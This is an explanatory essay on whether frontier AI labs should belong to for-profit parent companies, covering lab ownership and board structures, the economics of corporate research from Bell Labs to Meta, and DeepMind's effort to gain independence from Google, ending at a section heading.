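# Should Frontier AI Labs Belong to For-Profit Companies? Publication, Compute, Talent and Control

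## What it means for a research lab to be inside or outside a company

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A stand-alone lab is a company whose main business is its own models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A corporate lab is a research unit inside a company that earns most of its income from something else. The leading example is Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google and earns most of its income from advertising.

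Separation is any change that moves control of a lab away from its parent. The mildest form gives the lab a partly independent board. The most thorough is a full spin-off (or "spin-out"), which makes the lab a separate company, whether or not the former parent keeps a stake. Whether Alphabet or a similar company should separate its lab depends a good deal on what resources a frontier lab needs and who can supply them.

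### What a frontier lab does and what it needs

An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, researchers choose a design, collect a huge amount of text, images and code, and run a process that repeatedly nudges the parameters until the model predicts that material well. They then train the model further on specific tasks, test it and release it. The lab can keep the parameters on its own machines and sell access, or release the model with open weights, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model.

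Labs also produce knowledge that is not a product. Google DeepMind lists among its achievements AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Transformer, a model design. The Transformer came from Google Brain in 2017, before that team merged with another to form Google DeepMind. Almost all large language models now use it, including those of Google's competitors. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that others, even rivals, get from research they did not pay for. How much spills over depends partly on a lab's publication policy, its rules on what its staff may publish, when, and with whose approval. The policy may include an embargo, a fixed delay before a finished paper can be released.

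Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion the company had ever raised from investors. The difference has to come from customers or new investors. A corporate lab can also draw on the profits of its parent's older business.

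People are the last scarce input. Few researchers have directed a frontier training run, and they can change employers. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that several top researchers, including Gemini's co-lead, had left Google for competing labs.

### Four things that "independence" runs together

A lab can be independent in four senses, and it can easily have some of them without the others. People who call a lab independent may be thinking of who owns its shares, or of who sits on its board, which appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss that person. They may also mean that the lab covers its own costs, or that it alone holds the rights to its technology and so decides who may use, copy and sell its models.

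A company can control a lab without owning any of it. In an invented example, the forty researchers at a lab called Alder own all of its shares. A shipping company pays for all of Alder's chips under a contract that it can end at ninety days' notice. The contract also lets the shipping company name three of Alder's five directors and gives it a permanent licence to every model Alder trains.

Real arrangements are nearly as tangled. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company that builds the models when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation nonetheless appoints every director of that company and can replace any of them at any time, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake brings no power over who sits on the board. (Most of the Foundation's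 own directors sit on the company's board too, which makes the separation cleaner on paper than in the room.)

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030. The money for OpenAI's computing comes from several sources. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses Microsoft's business, noted that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips.

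Anthropic has divided the same powers by issuing different classes of share, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, sets out:

- Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares go mainly to "strategic business partners". They have the same economic rights as Class A and almost no votes.
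- Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects a majority of the board. The shares bring in no money.
- A single Class F share belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and it too brings in no money.

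So the shares with the most power have no claim on profits, and the partners who have invested heavily can vote on very little. The extent of the trust's power is open to interpretation. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### A scale of forms

Organisational forms can be ranked by how much control a parent company has over the lab. The parent has the most control over an internal division, which has no outside shareholders and whose budget, leaders and products the parent decides. Google DeepMind is an internal division. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, led it until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. The staff memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the change.

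The next arrangement is a subsidiary with its own leadership. It is legally a separate company, with its own directors and accounts, but the parent controls it through its shareholding. Isomorphic Labs, which applies AI to drug discovery, is a subsidiary of this kind within Alphabet. Axios calls it a "spinoff", a word the press uses loosely. Its leadership is not entirely separate, since Hassabis, who runs it, is also Alphabet's chief scientist.

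A spin-off in which the parent keeps a stake is further outside the company. The nearest current example is Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat are launching to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai and Hassabis describe the company as independent, with Google as a founding investor and cloud partner. It fits the definition imperfectly because Dean and a few senior colleagues left to start something new, whereas a true spin-off would take a working unit with its staff, models and contracts.

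A stand-alone company has no parent and is funded by investors and its own sales. Anthropic is the clearest case. The public has been able to buy its shares since November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO.

The laboratories furthest outside a company have no shareholders. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, trains language models and releases them with open weights. Governments fund public laboratories, as European states fund the physics laboratory CERN. No non-profit or public laboratory competes with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to build the strongest models. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which it said was "to help us scale our research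 and deployment efforts".

### Two legal forms

Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Discovery Loop are all public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that has shareholders and can pay them dividends, but its directors have a different duty from those of an ordinary company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs Anthropic, requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its founding certificate. In its certificate, Anthropic commits to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

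The duty is weak, because a director fulfils it with any decision that is informed, free of personal interest and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require more. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, however much the company's conduct affects other people. Those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The $2 million threshold makes it much easier to qualify to sue a large listed company. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion in October 2025, which makes 2% of the company worth about $10 billion. In a listed company such as Anthropic, about 27,000 shares would be enough at $74 each, the middle of the price range before its listing.

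The form therefore allows a board to give up profit for the public's sake but does little to make it do so. Anthropic made much the same point when it explained why it added the trust. It considered the legal latitude important, but not enough for the problems it expected more powerful AI to bring.

A British lab could choose a more radical form, the company limited by guarantee, which has no shares. Its members promise to contribute a fixed sum, often a token one, if the company fails, and they control it much as shareholders would. But as Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* explains, they hold nothing they could sell, so nobody can own or buy the company in the ordinary way. Non-profits commonly use this form and ban dividends in their own rules, because company law does not forbid a guarantee company to distribute its profits. Such a company can borrow, but it cannot raise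 money by offering investors a share in its success, and that restriction would affect a frontier lab more than almost any other organisation.

### Independence from a parent and independence from the market

A lab is independent of a parent if no other company can choose its leaders or direct its work. It is independent of the market if it can carry on without pleasing customers or investors. A rich endowment could give a lab both kinds of independence, but Anthropic has only the first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that the two companies would hold these stakes after the share sale, generally without votes. Yet about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of cloud providers, which bill the customers and keep a fee. Even without a vote, a provider can raise its fees or favour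 its own models. Anthropic described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Investors bring another kind of pressure. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz judged that this "was not good growth".

A corporate lab, by contrast, may go years without selling anything if its parent is patient and has large profits from elsewhere, although the parent can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Leaving such a parent would expose the lab to the market for the first time. Google DeepMind is no longer so sheltered, because it now builds the models for an app with more than 950 million monthly users.

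### The two arguments

The case for separation starts from a conflict between a parent's business and a lab's research. Dean gave a version of it when he left Google: according to Axios, he expected his new company to take some decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, with more freedom to do so than a public company allows. In premises:

1. A parent company will put its main business first whenever that business and the lab's research pull in different directions.
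2. What a frontier lab publishes, builds and releases affects many people outside the parent, through spillovers and through risks.
3. A lab outside the parent could give those people's interests more weight, and could keep researchers who would otherwise leave.
4. Such a lab could still obtain money and compute, from investors or by contract.

Therefore control of the lab should move away from the parent.

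The case against starts from compute. When Google merged its two AI teams in 2023, Pichai argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that a single team with Google's computing resources behind it would make much faster progress. The technology writer M.G. Siegler adds that Google has worked Gemini into so many parts of the company that nobody could really break it off. In premises:

1. Frontier research needs compute on a scale that very few organisations can pay for, and a parent with other profits can supply it steadily.
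2. A separated lab would have to get that money from investors and customers, whose demands would be at least as hard to resist as a parent's.
3. The lab's models and the parent's products depend on each other, so that dividing them would damage both.
4. The parent can grant whatever protection the research needs, such as a publication policy or an independent board, without giving up the lab.

Therefore the lab should stay where it is.

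## How large companies have organised research, from Bell Labs to Meta

The case against separation depends on a rich parent company continuing to fund research that may never earn back its cost. Some companies did so for decades, but most of them later cut back. Long before the cuts began, economists had explained why firms would be reluctant to fund such research.

### Why firms underfund research, and why some pay anyway

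Basic research aims to understand something, whether or not anyone can sell the result. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research, especially basic research.

Research is risky, and no insurer can sensibly cover its failure, because an insured firm would have much less reason to succeed. The firm also captures only part of the benefit. If its tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, everyone who then uses the metal for that property gains from the tests, as does a chemist who goes on to study related metals, but no workable patent law could make them all pay. Finally, a discovery costs the same to make whether one firm uses it or a thousand do, so society does best if everyone can use it free, but then the discoverer earns nothing.

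Firms underfund basic research the most because its results are used mainly in further research. The value of those results is hard to predict, and a firm is likely to profit from them only by keeping them from others, which slows everyone's research. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to fund basic research.

Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalled arguing that universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research than businesses because they were more willing to publish. He had also half believed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but gave up that view after studying the history of the transistor, which was developed in a telephone company's laboratory.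 Much basic research starts from a practical problem. Nelson counted computer science among the fields where this is normal, and in such fields a company may have good reasons to fund it.

One of those reasons is size. A corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, can bear the failures, and Arrow described such a corporation as its own insurance company. It may also be able to use the results in products it already sells.

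A firm may need its own scientists even to use other people's science. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the chemical company DuPont bought into a British method for making rayon in the 1910s and repeatedly failed to make it work, because nobody at DuPont understood the patents well enough. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that firms do basic research partly to stay in touch with outside scientists. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that doing research builds a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity. If they are right, spillovers from rivals can encourage a firm to do its own research as well as discourage it.

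Monopoly is the most disputed reason. A monopolist has money to spend and few rivals to copy its discoveries, but it already earns profits that a new invention might replace. Arrow showed this second effect in a model where an invention lowers the cost of making a product. Suppose buyers take 100 − *p* units at a price of *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and makes a profit of 400. If an invention cuts the cost to 50, it charges 75, sells 25 units and makes 625, so the invention is worth 225 to the monopolist.

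In a competitive industry, the price starts at 60 and firms sell 40 units. If an invention saves them 10 a unit, an outside inventor can charge the full saving as a royalty and collect 400. If the invention instead cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist gains 1,625 and the outside inventor gains 2,025. The difference of 400 equals the monopolist's profit before the invention.

The model does not account for copying, and Arrow granted that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value. So a monopoly can make a company better able to pay for research but less eager to use the results. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, showed both tendencies.

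### The retreat from science

American companies built their major research laboratories between about 1900 and the 1960s, and from around 1980 many of them pulled back from scientific research. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured this decline in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* by counting scientific articles with at least one author employed by a company. They matched 452,297 such articles, from 1980 to 2006, to 4,068 listed American companies that did research and development and held at least one patent. Articles per company fell by 20% a decade, and by more than 30% in the most influential quarter of journals.

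Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back. Even so, large firms patented more over the period, and their inventions drew on science as much as before. But judging by share and takeover prices, investors came to pay less for a company's scientific capability, while paying as much as ever for its patents.

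Arora and colleagues could not rule out that companies did the same research and merely stopped publishing it. But government survey data, which do not depend on publication, also suggest a shift away from research. Research made up about 30% of American business spending on research and development in 1985 and less than 20% in 2015. The rest went on development, the work of turning existing knowledge into products.

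The most likely explanation is that in-house science had become a worse investment for companies. After 1980, when a new law let universities own the patents from publicly funded work, companies could more easily buy ideas from universities and start-ups. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) models how universities first make corporate labs possible by training scientists, and later weaken them by helping start-ups. In the model, large firms can end up relying too much on start-ups. A firm can profit from bringing out one of several near-identical inventions, though the public would gain more from something different.

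To a company's owners, even a major scientific advance can look like a poor investment. Two IBM researchers won a Nobel Prize in 1986 for the scanning tunnelling microscope, but a former head of research told Arora and colleagues that IBM played it down to investors because it feared its share price would drop. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told MIT Technology Review that the microscope was "really a great tool" but that IBM would get nothing out of it.

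The article counts end in 2006, some years before Google and Facebook set up AI laboratories that published freely. Those laboratories looked like a return to an older kind of corporate research, with Bell Labs as its most prominent example.

### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

AT&T ran most of America's telephones through the Bell System, a group of companies. Its operating companies provided local service and bought their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned. Bell Labs did the research behind the equipment. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950. A third of them were professional scientists and engineers, about 1% of the US total.

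Telephone callers paid for Bell's research. Regulators let AT&T set charges that covered its costs and earned a permitted return on its capital, and *Innovation's Golden Triangle* (2016) traces Bell's scientific strength to its skilful use of that system before 1940. In *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, the historian of physics Michael Riordan (2010) put the contribution to research and development at a few pennies of every dollar spent on toll calls. This steady income let managers back projects that might not pay off for decades, if ever.

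Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, let the best scientists choose their own path as long as the topic might improve communications. In 1946 William Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, why the group's attempts at a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were blocking the electric field. Bell Labs encouraged Bardeen and Walter Brattain to study the physics of those surfaces, which they did for more than a year, until a lucky discovery in November 1947 led them to the transistor. If Kelly had demanded an amplifier by a fixed date, they might well have spent that year tinkering with the old design.

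AT&T did much less with its inventions than it could have. In 1934 the communications regulator found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using fewer than half of them. Bell Labs developed an answering machine the same year, but management kept it from the public because it feared people would use the telephone less (Schnitzer and Watzinger, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T*, 2023). AT&T was acting like Arrow's monopolist, which weighs an invention against the profits it would replace. The Bell System also adopted a number of Bell Labs' other technologies very slowly or never, according to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

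### Opening the patents in 1956

In 1949 the US government sued to split Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied against a split. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, left the Bell System whole, but AT&T had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications.

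To test whether other inventors then built more on Bell's work, Watzinger and colleagues compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents from other owners. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or around 1,000. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, while those from large, old companies rose by only about 6%.

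None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rivals there could now use Bell's patents but had almost no customers, because the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In the version published in an economics journal, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase, again only outside telecommunications.

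The public can get more out of a corporate lab without taking it away from its parent company, at least where the parent does not also control the customers. But it took a court to make this happen at Bell, and Bell was an unusually easy case. Bell's own patenting fell only a little, most likely because regulators still allowed it a return on its capital. A company without that protection might do less research if it had to give the results away.

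### The break-up of 1984

The government sued again in 1974, and this time it won a break-up, which took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, but lost the local monopoly that had helped to pay for the laboratory. Seven regional companies took over local telephone service and shared a smaller laboratory, Bellcore.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares American patents in the technologies Bell had worked on with patents in similar technologies where it had not been active. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields rose 19% relative to the others, or by 1,065 patents a year (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. They now had customers, because the share of equipment that Bell's companies bought from Western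 Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Bell's own patenting dropped by about 24%, but the number of its most important patents did not fall.

Riordan's account is gloomier. AT&T now had to compete with its former subsidiaries and new companies, and it became increasingly hard to justify research that might not contribute to profits within several years. In 1996 AT&T placed Bell Labs in a new company, Lucent.

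Both accounts can be true. Patents record inventions but miss much basic science, and the comparison covers patents filed up to 1990, when work begun under the monopoly could still have been producing them. The break-up seems to have helped telecommunications as a whole but harmed the long-range research that AT&T had been almost alone in funding. The events of 1984 are therefore a fair precedent for separating an AI lab to encourage wider innovation, but a much weaker one for separating it to protect its most speculative work.

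### Xerox PARC

Xerox, which made its money from photocopiers, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Researchers there built the first personal computer with a graphical user interface (windows and icons in place of typed commands), the laser printer and the Ethernet system for linking computers. A government-funded group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had already developed the mouse and forerunners of the graphical interface, and PARC hired many of the group's members.

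Ideas left PARC through people, much as they had arrived. Steve Jobs visited in 1979 and used what he saw in Apple's Lisa and Macintosh. Charles Simonyi, who had developed an easy-to-use word processor at PARC, joined Microsoft and oversaw the creation of its Office programs.

Xerox profited from some of PARC's inventions, so the popular story that it invented the future and gave it away is about half right. Arora and colleagues point out that the laser printer, which was close to the copier business, earned Xerox enough, at least for a time, to recoup its spending on PARC. Xerox did badly with inventions that needed a kind of business it did not have. Its researchers understood personal computers better than almost anyone, but this absorptive capacity did not solve that problem.

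Other managers drew a harsher lesson, and PARC became the standard warning against laboratories that lose touch with the company paying for them. Intel's founders had acted on a similar worry in 1968. At their previous company, Fairchild, they had seen how hard it was to move results from the laboratory to the factory, so they put research into Intel's production units. But production units seldom let research go a decade without success. As Arora and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, corporate research survives only if it is protected from the short-term targets of the business, but that protection can leave it disconnected from anything the company can use. Xerox turned PARC into a separate company in 2002.

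### Google merges its two laboratories

For nine years Google ran two AI research groups, one closer to its products than the other. The Brain team worked inside Google Research. DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, was more separate. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. Alphabet's accounts listed DeepMind under "Other Bets", the heading for investments with less immediate impact.

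OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used Google's Transformer design, much as other companies had used PARC's research. Google rushed out a rival called Bard. According to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* (2023), Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after Bard gave inaccurate information in a promotional video and a company event failed to impress.

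That same month Alphabet said it would move DeepMind's costs out of Other Bets and into its general corporate costs, because other parts of the company were now using the technology. The merger followed on 20 April. Pichai's main reason was speed, but he also said the research would "help power the next generation of our products and services", and promised that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis wrote about closer collaboration and simpler decisions.

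Some people doubted that haste and responsibility would go together. Alba and Love noted that workers had just told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. Silicon UK thought the merger might end DeepMind's time as an independent unit, two years after DeepMind had reportedly lost a long campaign for more autonomy. Complaints like these could support the objection that the merger served Google better than the public, because it combined two laboratories with different habits when Google was most anxious and gave product work to the one that had been freest to avoid it.

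Arrow's theory gives the objection some support. Early in a line of research, nobody knows which approach will succeed, so Arrow thought it important to begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the weaker ones as evidence came in. But a company with two teams training very large models pays twice for much the same work, and Google could reasonably think that language models were past the early stage. The merger looks like a sound business decision, given how widely people now use Gemini. It is much harder to know what a separate DeepMind would have discovered.

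### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Facebook, now Meta, founded its laboratory FAIR (Facebook AI Research) in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. LeCun set it up as an open laboratory whose researchers published their papers and much of their code, including PyTorch, a toolkit that competitors also use to build their models.

Meta could afford to be open because it sold advertising and used AI to rank posts, translate them and catch the ones that broke its rules. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that releasing the company's Llama models with open weights did not undercut its revenue, because selling access to models was not its business.

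FAIR had built the first Llama, but a product group took over the later versions. After Llama 4 disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025, Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whose data-labelling company, Scale AI, had just sold Meta a 49% stake. FAIR survived as one of several divisions in an organisation with other priorities, and a new team called TBD Lab took on the most advanced models. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the organisation, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. A month later LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company that would work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long doubted that language models could learn this.

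Microsoft has had a research laboratory that publishes widely since 1991, yet for frontier models it turned to OpenAI, in which it first invested in 2019. IBM had once relied on Microsoft in much the same way. In November 1980 it contracted Microsoft, then a small firm, to supply an operating system for its computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Perhaps with that in mind, Microsoft has since built a second source of models in-house. In 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI, and in November 2025 he announced a team there to build Microsoft's own advanced models.

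A stand-alone lab can also become part of a larger company. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought it in February 2026. Musk's stated reason was that AI would need more electricity than could easily be supplied on Earth, so data centres would have to go into orbit. He already controlled both companies, so the purchase did little to change who made the decisions, but it gave xAI, which had depended heavily on investors, access to SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet.

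### What the parent's profits allowed

The security of the parent company's main business seems to explain more of this history than the generosity of its managers. Regulation protected AT&T's income for about six decades after the First World War, so Bell Labs could plan for the long term. Xerox's strong copier business paid for PARC but gave the company no way to sell most of what PARC made. Advertising profits allowed Google's DeepMind to work for years on problems without an obvious product, and Meta's FAIR to give its results away.

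AT&T became less patient with research when it lost its monopoly, but Google and Meta tightened control while their advertising businesses were still making enormous profits. They could still afford undirected research. But a company is more willing to leave a laboratory alone when little depends on its results, and AI had changed from a sideline that might one day improve the main business into something that could displace it.

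This complicates the arguments both for and against separating a lab from its parent company. A parent can supply money steadily, as opponents of separation say, but it is likely to direct the research more closely just as the research begins to matter most. Separation would free the lab from a nervous parent but wouldn't provide a more patient owner. A stand-alone lab has no income from another business, such as copiers or telephone service, to support it while an idea fails, and it would lose the kind of insurance that Arrow thought a large corporation could offer research.

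## DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's founders asked for safeguards when they sold the lab to Google in 2014, rather than rely on a parent company's patience, and for years afterwards they tried to negotiate independence from Google. Their attempt is the fullest test so far of whether a corporate lab can leave its parent company.

The most detailed account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind by Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on his critics, including his estranged co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Mallaby said at the book's launch, recorded in the Council's *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, that Hassabis disliked the chapter about leaving Google, so it is probably not the version Hassabis would have told. Newspaper reporting supports the beginning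 and end of the story, but the evidence for the sums of money and the draft plans in between comes mostly from Mallaby.

### What the founders asked for in 2014

DeepMind sold itself because it was running out of ways to pay for its research. The investor Peter Thiel had backed it in 2010 but had lost interest by late 2012. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis had always told his staff the company would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But large companies had begun to bid for AI researchers, and he decided he had no choice but to sell.

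Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind. The founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI) it built, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions.

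Mallaby gives a less idealistic reason for turning Facebook down. Over dinner, Hassabis found Mark Zuckerberg just as excited about augmented reality and 3D printing as about AI, and concluded that Zuckerberg did not see what was special about AI. Elon Musk, who already held shares in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. LessWrong's *Book review: The Infinity Machine* (2026) concludes from Mallaby's account that Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. The conditions mattered to the founders, but they were choosing among buyers who could pay for chips.

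The ethics board was public knowledge from the start. Within days of the sale, *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (Lin and Selinger, 2014) asked what had worried DeepMind enough to insist on one. Google never made clear who would sit on the board or what powers it would have. This was a serious gap because Google, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could now replace the lab's directors, and the founders had sold the shares that might have let them make Google keep its promise.

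### The safety board meets

The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended, and DeepMind's leaders described their plans. Before the end of the year, Musk and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI as a rival, with Hoffman's support.

Hassabis was furious. As Mallaby tells it, the guests had "used what they had heard to double-cross him". They may not have needed what they heard. Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about the dangers of AI at a party that July, and he dined with Altman and several researchers a few weeks later. He also still resented losing DeepMind to Google. But even if Musk learned nothing useful at the meeting, it ended any prospect of this group acting as trusted overseers.

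It also exposed a problem any such board would face. People who understand frontier AI well enough to supervise a lab have often invested in it, have a rival project, or have the means to start one. A board of people without such interests would be easier to trust but might have to take the lab's word on technical questions.

OpenAI's arrival also weakened the original idea. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI in a single team, away from commercial pressure. A board overseeing DeepMind would then have overseen the technology itself, but with a second lab at work, it could control at most one of the competitors.

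### Larry Page, Sundar Pichai and a board of nine

Four days before the meeting at SpaceX, Google had announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet. Page, who became Alphabet's chief executive, wanted its businesses to run as separate companies under strong leaders. A more independent DeepMind fitted that plan, and Page favoured a spin-off.

Pichai took over Google itself in the same reorganisation, and he came to oppose the idea. From 2016 he described Google as moving towards an "AI-first" world, in which AI would be part of search, phones and everything else the company sold. He would have struggled to make this case to investors while Alphabet let go of its best-known AI lab.

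According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby's book shows signs of real tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, and makes Pichai seem a little short-sighted about how far AI might go. Pichai had a more modest view of AI than Page, but he fought harder to keep the lab because he needed things he could put into products, and employing the researchers helped with that. Page was interested in a distant goal, which DeepMind could pursue inside or outside Google.

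DeepMind's leaders proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent ones. Suppose each member has one vote and decisions require a simple majority of five. If DeepMind's and Alphabet's members vote as opposing blocks, each side needs two of the three independents to win. If the two blocks agree, their six votes are enough without the independents.

Such a board would have protected DeepMind against Alphabet quite well, but it would have protected the public only when the lab's leaders and Alphabet disagreed. Much would also have depended on who could appoint and remove the independent members, because Alphabet would have needed the support of only two of them to get its way.

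A board's power also depends on the company's legal structure, because Alphabet could have voted out the directors of an ordinary company if it had kept all the shares. The founders therefore considered a legal form used by non-profit groups, reasoning that no single company should control AI this powerful. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, lists a partial spin-off among the other options. A partial spin-off would have left Alphabet with a share of DeepMind's future value, whereas a non-profit form might have left it with a supply contract and no stake.

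### Trading, pledges and the problem of walking out

Independence would have brought back the funding problem that made DeepMind sell. The lab had no large customers outside Alphabet, and Mallaby puts Google's spending on its London research at nearly a billion dollars a year.

One possible source of independent income was an in-house project to trade on financial markets. A trader can profit from slightly better predictions without building a product, hiring a sales force or asking Google for access to its users. But a trading operation needs capital to start with, and its profits tend to shrink as competitors copy its methods. Even a successful one would have taken good researchers away from the work it was meant to fund, and DeepMind would have depended on trading profits instead of Google.

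The founders also prepared to leave without Google's agreement. They would resign, take as many colleagues as they could, and start again with $5 billion in pledges from wealthy backers. Hoffman was to provide $1 billion. (He had been in the room at SpaceX in 2015 and had then supported OpenAI, so either Hassabis had forgiven him or a billion dollars helped.)

$5 billion would have lasted a little over five years at the rate Google was spending, and less if costs kept rising. The new lab would also have had to buy compute, quite possibly from Google or one of its competitors. Hassabis had turned Musk away because Musk lacked computers, and walking out of Google would have left Hassabis with much the same problem.

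The first legal obstacle was the researchers' employment contracts. English courts will enforce a clause that temporarily stops an employee from joining a competitor, provided it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs. Such clauses could have kept senior staff idle for months, and anyone who recruited colleagues before leaving could have faced a lawsuit.

Ownership of inventions was the second obstacle. Under British law, employers generally own the inventions researchers make as part of their normal duties and the copyright in code they write at work. DeepMind's programs, trained models and unpublished results would have stayed with the company, which Google owned. Researchers who left could have used their general skills and any published work not covered by a patent, but they would have had to rebuild the rest.

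A walk-out is still possible. In 2021 about fifteen people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic without taking any models with them, and two years later Amazon and Google agreed to invest billions in it. The LessWrong review concludes from this that a lab could raise enough money independently, though with difficulty. Mallaby disagrees, at least about DeepMind in 2014, because he thinks its research needed too much capital for it to refuse to sell.

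Anthropic's example gives the founders' case only limited support. Anthropic started small and increased its spending as its funding grew. Hassabis wanted to move hundreds of people at once and keep them working on the same problems, so he would have needed most of the money on the first day. He also disliked raising money, which was one of his reasons for selling to Google.

### From the staff announcement to the end of the talks

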